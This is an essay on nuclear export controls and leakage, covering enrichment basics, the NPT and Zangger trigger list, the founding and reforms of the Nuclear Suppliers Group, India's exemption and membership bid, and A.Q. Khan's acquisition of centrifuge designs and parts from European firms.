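# Nuclear technology leakage through suppliers outside nonproliferation controls, and what it teaches about AI

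## What supplier controls try to stop

Nuclear supplier controls are the rules by which exporting states decide what nuclear material, equipment and know-how their companies may sell abroad, to whom and on what conditions. They are meant to keep states without nuclear weapons from buying the means to make them. The best-known common rules are those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a voluntary group of exporting states formed in 1975, after India tested a nuclear device. The controls have never fully worked. Pakistan built up its uranium enrichment programme with goods and expertise from Europe, and the programme's head, A.Q. Khan, then ran a network that sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. There are about fifty years of evidence on such leakage, in which controlled goods or know-how reach buyers the controls are meant to exclude. This evidence has also been relevant to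 artificial intelligence (AI) since 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI.

### Why fissile material is the hard part

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons that can split further atoms in a chain reaction. The two most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, names the shortage of weapon-usable material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. Libya's case is consistent with this. By the end of 2003 it had drawings for nearly all of a working warhead, but it still lacked the parts to assemble the enrichment machines it had ordered, according to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit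 Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006). The paper, by two analysts at a Washington institute that tracks nuclear programmes, calls making nuclear explosive material the most difficult step.

One route to a bomb starts from uranium ore. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so to "enrich" uranium (raise its share of uranium-235), engineers have to exploit the very small difference in mass. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium in gaseous form at great speed, which drives the heavier uranium-238 outward. One centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands in a chain. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to at most about 5 percent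 uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer more than 90 percent.

The other route goes through a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers this separation easier than enrichment, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated chemically. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer from May 2026, considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment. Both can be right, because the chemistry is simpler but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs thick shielding and remote handling, and the state must also have a suitable reactor. For a government that wants to buy its way to a bomb unnoticed, hiding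 the plant probably matters more than simpler chemistry, and most of the history of leakage is about centrifuges.

The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit (SWU). It measures how much sorting a job requires, and depends only on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste. Because the type of machine doesn't matter, analysts can use SWU to compare a small old centrifuge with a large new one, or a whole plant with the needs of a bomb. Holdren calculates that, with natural uranium as the starting material and waste at 0.3 percent, a kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 percent takes 7.29 SWU and a kilogram of bomb material at 93 percent takes 202.

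Most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade is done by the reactor-fuel stage, despite the wide gap between those two numbers. A plant needs about 232 kilograms of natural uranium to produce one kilogram at 93 percent. By the time the uranium reaches 5 percent, only about 20 kilograms are left in the process, and the rest has been removed as waste. By Holdren's calculation, a state that feeds 5 percent fuel into its centrifuges has already done 71 percent of the work of making bomb material.

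A large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU of enrichment every year, while a bomb of the simplest design needs about 10,000 in total and a more efficient one about half that. A plant that can fuel one reactor could therefore enrich enough uranium for 15 to 30 bombs a year if its operators reconfigured it. Exporters cannot prevent this by selling only "peaceful" enrichment equipment, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

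The SWU also shows why a secret programme has to buy on a large scale. A modern commercial centrifuge in Europe or the United States delivers about 50 SWU a year, by Holdren's figures, and the oldest Iranian type delivers 1 at most. At that lower rate, enriching the uranium for one simple bomb would take about ten thousand machines a full year. Albright and Hinderstein count roughly a hundred parts in each P2, the second type of centrifuge that Pakistan used. A state that cannot make those parts at home must order them, or the metals and machine tools to make them, from abroad, and supplier controls apply to those orders.

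### What the treaty requires of exporters

The legal basis is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

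Under Article III.2 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), a party may supply two classes of goods for peaceful purposes to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards apply to the nuclear material concerned. The first class is nuclear material itself (uranium, thorium and plutonium), and the second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material. This condition matters most when the customer has not joined the treaty, because that customer may have made no other promise about nuclear weapons.

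The treaty's drafters left "especially designed or prepared" undefined, but exporters need to know whether it covers a particular pump or pipe. Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to settle this. The Zangger Committee (2000), as the group became known after its Swiss chairman, later described what they agreed. Members drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty had to agree not to divert the material to nuclear explosives, to accept IAEA safeguards on the supply, and not to pass the goods on to another state outside the treaty unless that state also accepted safeguards. Members decided that the agreement would not be legally binding. Each would apply the list through its own export law, so how well the controls work depends on those laws and the officials who apply them.

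### What safeguards cover

A government declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declarations against records, measurements and what they find on site. In 2024 the IAEA applied these safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. Inspectors can raise an alarm, but they cannot physically stop a government from taking material, and they need its cooperation to know what is there. In January 2026 the IAEA wrote to Iran that it needed declarations, reports and access to the affected sites before it could conclude that Iran had not diverted any material (IAEA 2026).

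How much inspectors may examine depends on the type of safeguards agreement. Under a comprehensive agreement, often called full-scope safeguards, a state accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The NPT requires this of every party without nuclear weapons. An item-specific agreement covers only the material, facilities and equipment it names. India, Pakistan and Israel, all outside the NPT, have placed civil facilities under item-specific agreements, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group.

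A state outside the treaty can buy a reactor under item-specific safeguards. Inspectors count the fuel going in and coming out, and the exporter has met its duty under Article III.2 as the Zangger Committee read it. But the same state may also run its own enrichment plant, which inspectors have no right to enter. The imported reactor remains in compliance even if engineers it helped train move to that plant. The IAEA's rules for item-specific safeguards, which date from the 1960s and are reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), describe peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of material for weapons. Suppliers could close this gap by requiring full-scope safeguards as a condition of sale, but they would lose customers who refuse them. In 1995 the parties to the NPT agreed that new supply arrangements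 should carry that condition.

### How an export licence works

Governments, rather than any international body, issue export licences, each under its own law. The details vary, but the procedure has four steps. A manufacturer of precision machine tools might, for example, receive an order from a trading company abroad.

1. The manufacturer looks the product up on its government's list of controlled goods. The list takes in the trigger-list items and usually a second group, dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as weapons-related ones.
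2. If the product is on the list, the manufacturer applies to the licensing office and states what it wants to sell, how many, to whom and for what purpose.
3. The buyer supplies an end-user certificate, a signed document that names who will use the goods and for what. It commonly includes a promise not to resell them without permission.
4. Officials check the story. They may ask whether the buyer exists, whether its business has any need for such a machine, and whether intelligence agencies know the name. They then grant or refuse the licence, and customs officers at the port can compare the cargo with the papers. Some governments also visit the buyer later to see whether the machine is where the certificate puts it.

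Much of this relies on trust. Exporters don't have to apply for a licence to sell a product that isn't on the list, unless the country has a catch-all control, which lets officials stop an unlisted item if it may serve a weapons programme. The buyer describes itself in the certificate, so a front company, whose stated business hides the real customer, can sign one as easily as an honest firm. Even a careful official in the exporting country mostly sees the first buyer, and what that buyer does with the goods falls under another government's law.

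Dual-use items are the hardest to control. A finished centrifuge rotor has one plausible purpose, but a good lathe or a vacuum pump has hundreds, and factories everywhere buy them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study for the US Congress, made the general point that the feasibility of controlling such goods depends on how widely industry uses them for other things. Refusing every sale would damage ordinary trade, so officials judge the customer more than the product, even though the customer's identity is the easiest part of the transaction to fake.

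### Three ways leakage happens

Sometimes a state inside the common rules sells something the rules do not cover. Most of the machine tools and furnaces for Libya's planned centrifuge workshop came from or through Europe, and Albright and Hinderstein found that this equipment was not necessarily on the nuclear dual-use list. Such gaps can come from the way governments write the rules. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection of US government papers, points out that Article III and the first trigger list covered equipment but not technology, meaning the knowledge needed to build and run it. Gaps can also come from delay, as when the Zangger Committee added further detail on gas centrifuges to its list in February 1984, years after Khan began buying for Pakistan's centrifuge programme in the 1970s.

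Sometimes the seller is a state outside the rules. China, which joined the NSG only in 2004, gave Pakistan significant help with nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. An outside supplier can also do harm by giving states that follow the rules a reason to break them. In March 1974, US officials worried about France, which had refused to sign the NPT. They reasoned, in a paper published by the National Security Archive, that if French companies sold trigger-list goods without safeguards, other exporters might stop following the list to avoid losing business.

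Sometimes private firms make or forward the goods in countries whose governments do not check. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how a Malaysian company made centrifuge parts for Libya, and how the network sent such parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates and had them repackaged there. The company's owners seem not to have known what they were part of, and Malaysia's government had not decided to arm anyone. When China helped Pakistan, by contrast, diplomats could at least complain to the government responsible. The remedy for private workshops and traders is law and policing in every country where such a firm might set up.

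A single transfer can combine all three. Libya's purchase included unlisted European tools, an apparently Chinese warhead design, and Malaysian parts shipped through Dubai. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA when the network came to light, described components designed in one country, made in a second, shipped by traders in a third, and assembled in a fourth for use in a fifth. The licensing officer at the start of such a route sees only an order from an ordinary manufacturer, and customs officers along the way see boxes in transit.

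## How India's 1974 test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay that Canada had supplied before the NPT existed. The United States had supplied the heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets this type of reactor run on natural uranium, so India did not need an enrichment plant. Its engineers extracted the plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified US papers, describes the safeguards on both the reactor and the heavy water as weak.

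### A promise of peaceful use

India had promised both suppliers that it would use the reactors for peaceful purposes, but the promises did not expressly rule out a peaceful nuclear explosion. The idea seemed less absurd then than it does now. Some engineers hoped to use such explosions for excavation, and the NPT has an article on sharing their benefits. In February 1972, US State Department analysts predicted that India would probably claim that a "peaceful" device was consistent with its agreements.

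Both suppliers tried to close the loophole by telling India how they interpreted its promise. In October 1970 the State Department warned Indian officials that nobody could distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, and that a test would be incompatible with India's agreements with the United States. At about the same time, India stopped releasing statistics on plutonium production, and the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned that Canadian plutonium must not go into any nuclear device. But the suppliers sent these interpretations years after the sale, and India had not accepted them. In March 1972 a State Department official told a Canadian diplomat that punitive measures after a test would depend on whether India had violated existing agreements, which the wording of those agreements left unclear.

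The suppliers also had little warning. US intelligence agencies gave India's programme low priority, and in August 1972 they put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even". Five months before the explosion, the US embassy in New Delhi thought an early test was less likely than in previous years.

Canada punished India by cutting off reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union replaced it as a supplier. According to Hungarian diplomatic papers described by the National Security Archive, Moscow had privately tried to discourage the test but did not criticise it afterwards. Although the Soviet Union was a sponsor of the NPT and was careful to sell India only safeguarded technology, its sales softened Canada's penalty. A supplier that cut off exports alone could expect another supplier to weaken its penalty in the same way.

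One month after the test, on 18 June 1974, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger met Canadian foreign minister Mitchell Sharp. Canada's safeguards had failed to stop India from using spent reactor fuel for a bomb, and Kissinger conceded that the American ones had been "lousy" too. Sharp asked how governments could prevent nuclear technology from spreading, and what he should tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy. The National Security Archive, which published the record, concludes that Kissinger had no answer.

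### What the existing rules missed

American officials had identified the main gaps in March 1974, two months before the test. One was that the Zangger Committee's trigger list, which followed the wording of the NPT, left out technology, so a company that refused to ship a reprocessing plant without safeguards could still sell the drawings. The treaty's wording has not changed since. Speaking to NPT members on behalf of the NSG's chair, Tropepi (2026) said in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that Article III.2 does not cover exports of technology, such as the design information for building a reactor, or of dual-use equipment.

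The other gap was France, which had not joined the NPT and so was also outside the committee. The committee's founders were all parties or prospective parties to the treaty, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026).

The wording of the agreements failed to prevent India's test, and the suppliers could not enforce their reading of the agreements. Neither gap played a part, because Canada had sold a complete reactor rather than drawings, and France was not involved. But the explosion showed that a country could turn civil imports into a bomb, at a time when exporters were competing for new customers. France was planning to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and West Germany was negotiating to sell Brazil key parts of the fuel cycle, the chain of plants that make and process reactor fuel. The United States was discussing reactor sales to Israel,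 Egypt and Iran. On 3 June 1974, sixteen days after the test, Kissinger signed a directive calling for talks among suppliers on "common principles" for selling enrichment technology.

### Bringing France to London

Kissinger had shown little interest in the NPT before then. At a staff meeting on 2 August 1974, he decided to go ahead with a suppliers' group on the condition that other governments shared the work. He argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, and said he was reluctant to see the country "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". Later that month, his advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a small, discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters. He chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach agreement.

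The State Department set out its proposals in a five-point paper, prepared first for Moscow in October. Suppliers would not sell non-nuclear-weapon states anything for peaceful nuclear explosives, and would require IAEA safeguards on nuclear supplies. They would show "special restraints" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and set stringent conditions for exports to unstable regions. The special restraints included comprehensive safeguards and a preference for plants under multinational ownership, which no single government could easily turn to weapons work.

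By 21 December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, but Japan had not replied. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, including France. This gave the French government unusual bargaining power, because the Americans wanted West Germany there. They were increasingly worried that the safeguards on the German sale to Brazil were too loose.

French diplomats hesitated for reasons beyond sales. They feared that other countries would accuse France of joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves against states outside the treaty, and that the other suppliers would isolate France in the talks and press it to accept policies it disliked. Kissinger's advisers thought France also had reasons to cooperate. It had nuclear weapons of its own and gained nothing if others acquired them, and its civil programme depended on highly enriched uranium from the United States. President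 Gerald Ford raised the matter with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in Martinique in December 1974. The Americans did not know that Giscard had already become more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons.

After further secret talks, the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, asked for assurances that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not apply to contracts French companies had already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential. Kissinger accepted on 18 April 1975 and confirmed the terms in a letter. Seven governments met in London on 25 April: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany.

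Each concession had a drawback. The consensus rule meant that the most reluctant member could limit what the group agreed. When French officials remarked that the outcome would be the least common denominator, George Vest, who led the American side, replied that this was the nature of such activities. Because the rules would not apply to earlier contracts, the Pakistani and Brazilian deals, which had helped to make the talks urgent, were still left to bilateral argument. Confidentiality made the group look like the secret club that French diplomats had been afraid of joining.

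France also kept full-scope safeguards out of the guidelines. Canada, having seen what India did with one reactor, wanted exporters to make them a condition of sale. The French replied in September 1975 that this amounted to imposing NPT obligations on countries that had not joined. They instead proposed what they called the "contamination principle", under which safeguards would follow any material that an exported facility produced. They said this would be equivalent in practice to the Canadian proposal, which seems doubtful. A country that mined its own uranium and processed it in its own plant would have nothing to declare, because it had used no imports. But Kissinger would not risk losing France, and Canada gave way. Trudeau told him in October that "crass business interests" saw the spread of weapons as unstoppable and wanted to get on with selling.

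Kissinger probably could not have got much more. If the group had adopted strict rules without France, West Germany and Japan would probably have stayed out too, and customers could then have bought from any of the three. The resulting group had weak rules, but it included exporters from both sides of the Cold War, including France, which rejected the NPT.

### What the guidelines contained

The seven governments settled the guidelines in November 1975. Like the Zangger Committee's list, they were not legally binding. Suppliers would ask buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosive devices of any kind, so a buyer could no longer avoid the promise by calling a device peaceful. Suppliers would transfer trigger-list items only under IAEA safeguards, and buyers would have to physically protect installations and materials. Suppliers also promised restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing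 technology. The United States had wanted to require suppliers to help run such plants, but the others objected, so the guidelines only encouraged it. Members would also consult regularly about sensitive cases.

The two-page trigger list drew on the Zangger Committee's list but added technology, including know-how for running a gas centrifuge plant. This was probably the most useful change of 1975 for a government trying to stop an enrichment programme, although export officials find a drawing or an experienced engineer harder to stop than a shipment of equipment.

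Dual-use items were not on the list. Officials understood the problem at the time, and it became acute in 1978 and 1979, when British officials discovered that Khan's network was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that centrifuges need. Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements, but warned that they would not stop a country from developing the technology by itself. The two weaknesses were connected, because a country that wanted to build its own enrichment plant could still buy the ordinary industrial goods for it abroad.

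### The "cartel" objection

In 1976 the group admitted Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, but its members were still industrial states that met in private to decide what other countries could buy. In September 1977 the members agreed to have the IAEA publish the guidelines, partly to answer complaints from developing countries about a "secret cartel". The State Department had been reluctant, not least because publication would reveal that the guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards. The text became public in February 1978.

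India objected to supplier groups most persistently. *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* (Sood, 2018) recounts that Indian officials in the 1970s and 1980s regarded these groups as a new form of colonialism that kept civilian technology from developing countries. They pointed out that the same powers were enlarging their own nuclear arsenals. Instead of export rules agreed among a few like-minded governments, India wanted disarmament agreements that all countries would negotiate and that would bind them equally. Some richer countries also suspected commercial motives. Sood writes that France and Germany saw the American and Canadian push for stricter controls as an attempt to shut them out of export markets.

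The group has published a reply, which its members last revised for the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The members say they have no mechanism for limiting supply and never decide collectively on a licence. Few parties to the NPT have had applications refused, and almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Most members lack a complete fuel cycle and import much of what they need, so they have to give the same assurances as any other buyer. A country outside the group can declare that it follows the guidelines without applying to join.

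This is a fair answer to the charge that the group starves developing countries of nuclear power, though outsiders cannot easily check the claim about refusals while the group's meetings are confidential. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that a few exporters write rules for everyone. That complaint is true, and the members acknowledge that outsiders had no part in making the rules. Membership has since grown to 48 governments, the most of any multilateral export control regime, according to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025). The sentiment also persists inside the group. At its fiftieth-anniversary meeting in Cape Town in July 2025, the South African foreign minister, Lamola, said that countries seeking peaceful nuclear energy were claiming an entitlement, not asking for a favour (*Nuclear Suppliers Group Plenary meeting*).

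### Thirteen quiet years and the reforms of 1992

President Jimmy Carter's administration reversed Kissinger's approach in 1977 and lobbied the group to adopt full-scope safeguards. Most members agreed, but France and West Germany did not. French officials said that the group had achieved its objectives and talked of withdrawing. Washington persuaded France to stay, but in 1978 the members stopped meeting because they could not agree on what to do next. The guidelines remained in force, but the group no longer updated them. The United States approached other members individually, asking them to block particular dual-use exports to countries such as Pakistan.

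The members did not meet again until 1991. The year before, a committee at a conference of NPT parties had recommended full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, but consensus for tougher controls came only after the Gulf War, when Western governments learned how far Iraq's secret weapons programme had advanced. Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and used them to make equipment that was on the trigger list. The group had left dual-use items out of the guidelines in 1975 and took sixteen years to act on the omission.

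In Warsaw in 1992, the members adopted a second set of guidelines, which covered dual-use items and listed the goods they judged both significant and controllable. They also agreed to tell one another when they refused to export a listed item, and not to approve a similar sale without first consulting the member that had refused. A front company that was refused a machine tool in one country could no longer count on the next country not knowing about it, at least if both belonged to the group.

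The members also made full-scope safeguards a condition for new exports of trigger-list items to any non-nuclear-weapon state, fifteen years after the Carter administration had first asked for this. By then the Soviet Union had broken up. France joined the NPT that same year, so French officials no longer had to defend staying outside it.

The full-scope rule was aimed at countries such as India and Pakistan, which had only item-specific agreements. It would not have stopped Iraq, which had a full-scope agreement and hid its programme from the inspectors. The relevant reforms for Iraq were the dual-use list and a principle the members added in 1994, which requires a supplier to be satisfied that a sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer's treaty commitments are in order. Neither reform dealt with goods from countries outside the group, such as China, which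 had joined the NPT in 1992 but had not yet joined the NSG.

### The exemption for India

India could not meet the full-scope condition without opening its weapons facilities to inspection. The group reaffirmed its guidelines after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In July 2005, India and the United States issued a joint statement that raised the prospect of civil nuclear trade, and the group had to consider whether to make an exception for India.

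The members agreed to exempt India at a special meeting on 6 September 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lets them sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. In return, they took note of India's steps and commitments. India would separate its civil facilities from its military ones, place the civil ones under safeguards, and accept an additional protocol (an agreement that widens inspectors' access). It would also tighten its export controls, follow the NSG's guidelines, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Members report the transfers they approve and can meet if they think it necessary, so they would presumably decide how to respond to a new Indian test if one took place.

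Supporters of the exemption could argue that refusing to trade with India had not stopped it from building nuclear weapons. Sood describes how, after the cut-off that followed 1974, part of India's nuclear establishment came to treat self-reliance as an article of faith. The exemption at least brought more Indian facilities under inspection and got India to promise to follow the exporters' rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also mentioned India's energy needs in its decision. Supporters could also point to India's export record, which included nothing equivalent to Khan's nuclear sales. Sood calls that record "impeccable", which is too generous as a description of India's conduct in general, given how it had used Canada's reactor. He also reports that dual-use chemicals from Indian manufacturers reached Iran and Iraq when chemical weapons were in use there.

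One argument against India's exception is that it weakens the incentive created by the 1992 rule. The members reserved nuclear trade for countries that accepted full inspection, which gave countries a practical reason to join the NPT or at least accept its safeguards. India now gets the trade without doing either. The National Security Archive's editors write that the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime". Even perfect inspection of India's civil facilities would not remove the concern, because importing fuel for power reactors leaves India more of its own uranium for weapons.

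Australia has faced the same objections to selling uranium to India. It agreed to the sales in 2014, but a parliamentary committee then advised it to delay exports until India met conditions on safeguards and inspections. The two governments did not announce the final arrangements until 9 July 2026. Davenport (2026), in *Australia Clears Path to Export Uranium to India*, reports that the arrangements include procedures for tracking the uranium, though neither government has explained how these will work. The treaty that makes the South Pacific a nuclear-weapon-free zone bars Australia from selling nuclear material to countries without the safeguards the NPT requires. Critics have argued since 2011 that India's safeguards, which cover only certain civil facilities, do not meet that standard. India's additional protocol also omits some of the main transparency provisions in the IAEA's model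 text.

The exemption looks like a reasonable bargain over India but a poor precedent. The group got something from a country that was not going to disarm. But it also showed that a country could stay outside the treaty, build weapons and eventually obtain nuclear trade if it had a powerful enough ally. China has tried to obtain similar benefits for Pakistan and argues that the group should consider Pakistan's membership alongside India's, according to *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, a note from the Indian defence think tank CAPSS.

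### India's membership bid

The exemption lets India buy from the group's members but gives it no say in the rules. India applied for membership in 2016. The members met in Seoul that June and reached no decision, saying only that they would keep discussing the technical, legal and political aspects of admitting states outside the NPT, according to World Nuclear News's *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). Sood blames China. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, in Pakistan's The News International, also names Switzerland and Austria among the countries that held out. It says the United States had less leverage than in 2008, when, by its account, Washington pressured other members.

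The group has never settled whether it should be limited to governments committed to non-proliferation or include every country able to export nuclear goods. NPT membership is a sensible test for the first kind of group, but India should belong to the second, which is what the group aimed to be when it courted France in 1975. The group's criteria allow either approach, because being a party to the NPT or an equivalent agreement is only one of several factors that members "should" consider. Members could therefore admit India without amending the criteria, but they would have to agree by consensus. Kissinger conceded the consensus rule to protect France from pressure, and it now allows any one member to keep India out. If India were admitted before Pakistan, it could use the same rule to keep Pakistan out.

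Ten years after India applied to join the group, its bid has made little progress. The United States repeated its support in June 2023, according to Lokmat Times' *US reaffirms support for India's entry into Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2023). Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, noted that the group said tersely in its public statements that it was still considering the pending applications. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), which South Africa's foreign ministry published after the Cape Town meeting, does not mention India. The bid was still open in June 2026, when Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to it, as The Tribune reported in *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

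India's Department of Atomic Energy told parliament on 31 July 2025 that no NSG member explicitly opposes India's membership, but that some raise procedural objections, "ostensibly" because India is outside the NPT (*India's Application for Membership to the NSG*, 2025). It added that the government had no plan to sign the treaty in order to join the group.

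## How Pakistan got centrifuge technology from Europe

The suppliers who met in London in 1975 worried mostly about sales of complete plants, such as the reprocessing plant that France had agreed to build for Pakistan. France backed out of that sale in 1978. By then Pakistan had spent three years buying parts for a centrifuge plant from European companies, often without breaking any export law. Pakistan knew what to buy and from whom largely because of one employee of a Dutch engineering firm.

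### Khan's job in the Netherlands

Abdul Qadeer Khan left Pakistan in 1961 to study in Europe. In May 1972, after a doctorate in metallurgy at Leuven in Belgium, he joined FDO, a Dutch research laboratory. FDO was a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, a consortium that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. Khan worked on strengthening the metal parts of centrifuges so that the machines could spin faster. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a Norwegian defence institute's study based on press reports and government sources, found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him there. His thesis supervisor had recommended him because he had the right skills.

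FDO obtained a limited security clearance for Khan, partly on the grounds that his wife was Dutch, though she was a Dutch-speaking South African with a British passport. The clearance did not cover Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo, but Khan visited it with his employers' consent within a week of starting work, and many times afterwards. The plant had strict security rules, but the staff did not take them very seriously. In late 1974 Khan was given secret documents on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and the more advanced G-2, to translate into Dutch, and he spent 16 days with them unsupervised.

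Khan offered his services to Pakistan in a letter to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in September 1974, four months after India's test. He was told to stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, where Khan worked, recalled many years later to the BBC journalist Gordon Corera that Khan had asked him for pictures of centrifuges, and that he had warned his superiors in 1975. In October 1975 FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work at the insistence of the Dutch authorities, who had decided, on American advice, to watch him rather than arrest him. On 15 December he left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and later resigned by letter.

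Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, writes that Khan took copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 companies. Breivik and Toft write more cautiously that analysts assume he took designs, assembly instructions and a list of about a hundred suppliers, and that accounts differ on which designs. No court judgment settles what he took. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison for stealing centrifuge information, but he appealed, and the case collapsed in 1985 because he had never properly received the summons. Prosecutors did not try again because they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or recover the documents. Pakistan's machines are better evidence, because its P2 centrifuge was an adapted G-2.

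### Why the list of suppliers mattered

Pakistan lacked the industry and scientific knowledge to build an enrichment plant unaided. With only the drawings, its buyers would have had to find companies that could work unusual metals very precisely and pay for their failed attempts. The list named companies that already supplied FDO and Urenco. These companies had the machines and the practical skill, and an order for something close to their usual product needed little explanation. The list also showed how much of a centrifuge plant Urenco bought from outside firms.

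The purchases began before Khan left. In August 1975, S.A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, asked a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. Analysts widely believe that Khan supplied the information behind these early orders. Two Dutch companies later delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. The rotor is the part of the centrifuge that spins. Dutch officials had asked the companies not to deliver the tubes, but there was no export ban to stop them, and the companies were unwilling to turn down such a large order.

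Pakistan's agents split their orders among firms in different countries. A manufacturer that received an order for power supplies had no reason to know about the steel tubes ordered elsewhere. Middlemen also stood between the manufacturers and the real customer. In Britain the buyer was a supply agent called Weargate, and a German company, TEAM, also bought inverters for Pakistan. The British government noticed the pattern only after several such purchases. It told other governments that "piecemeal" orders for inverters of certain specifications pointed to a centrifuge plant, according to the State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978).

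### The inverters from Swindon

Inverters change the frequency of an electric current, and many industries use them. The ones Pakistan wanted came from a factory in Swindon owned by the British arm of Emerson Electric, an American company.

*The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig, 2014), a doctoral thesis based on British and American government archives, gives the fullest account. British officials learned of a first order for inverters in late 1976 and failed to stop it over the next year. West Germany took nine months to answer a British enquiry and then denied any responsibility for the export. The Foreign Office and the Department of Energy each seemed to think the other should decide. In October 1977, experts at the Ministry of Defence concluded that the inverters could only be for uranium enrichment. They estimated that one inverter could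 run 1,000 centrifuges and that the whole order could support production of ten or more weapons a year. "Our advice is to stop the export if at all possible," one of them wrote, but it was too late.

That estimate implies a large order or very good centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein's figures for the P1, Pakistan's first type of centrifuge, imply that 500 machines make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium in a year. Ten bombs a year would take about 20,000 machines and twenty inverters. But Craig describes the shipments that reached Rawalpindi in 1977 as small.

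In March 1978 E.S. Harris, Emerson's managing director in Swindon, who had passed on suspicions before, told the Department of Energy that Weargate had asked for a quotation on a much larger order, worth about £2 million. He said the specification resembled that of the inverters at Britain's own centrifuge plant at Capenhurst. *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a press report in the Foreign Office's file that later put the contract at £1.25 million for 12 large inverters. Weargate's customer said they were for a textile mill. Kit Burdess, a British diplomat in Islamabad, knew the mill and said it had no means of spinning cloth and made its products from material manufactured elsewhere in Pakistan.

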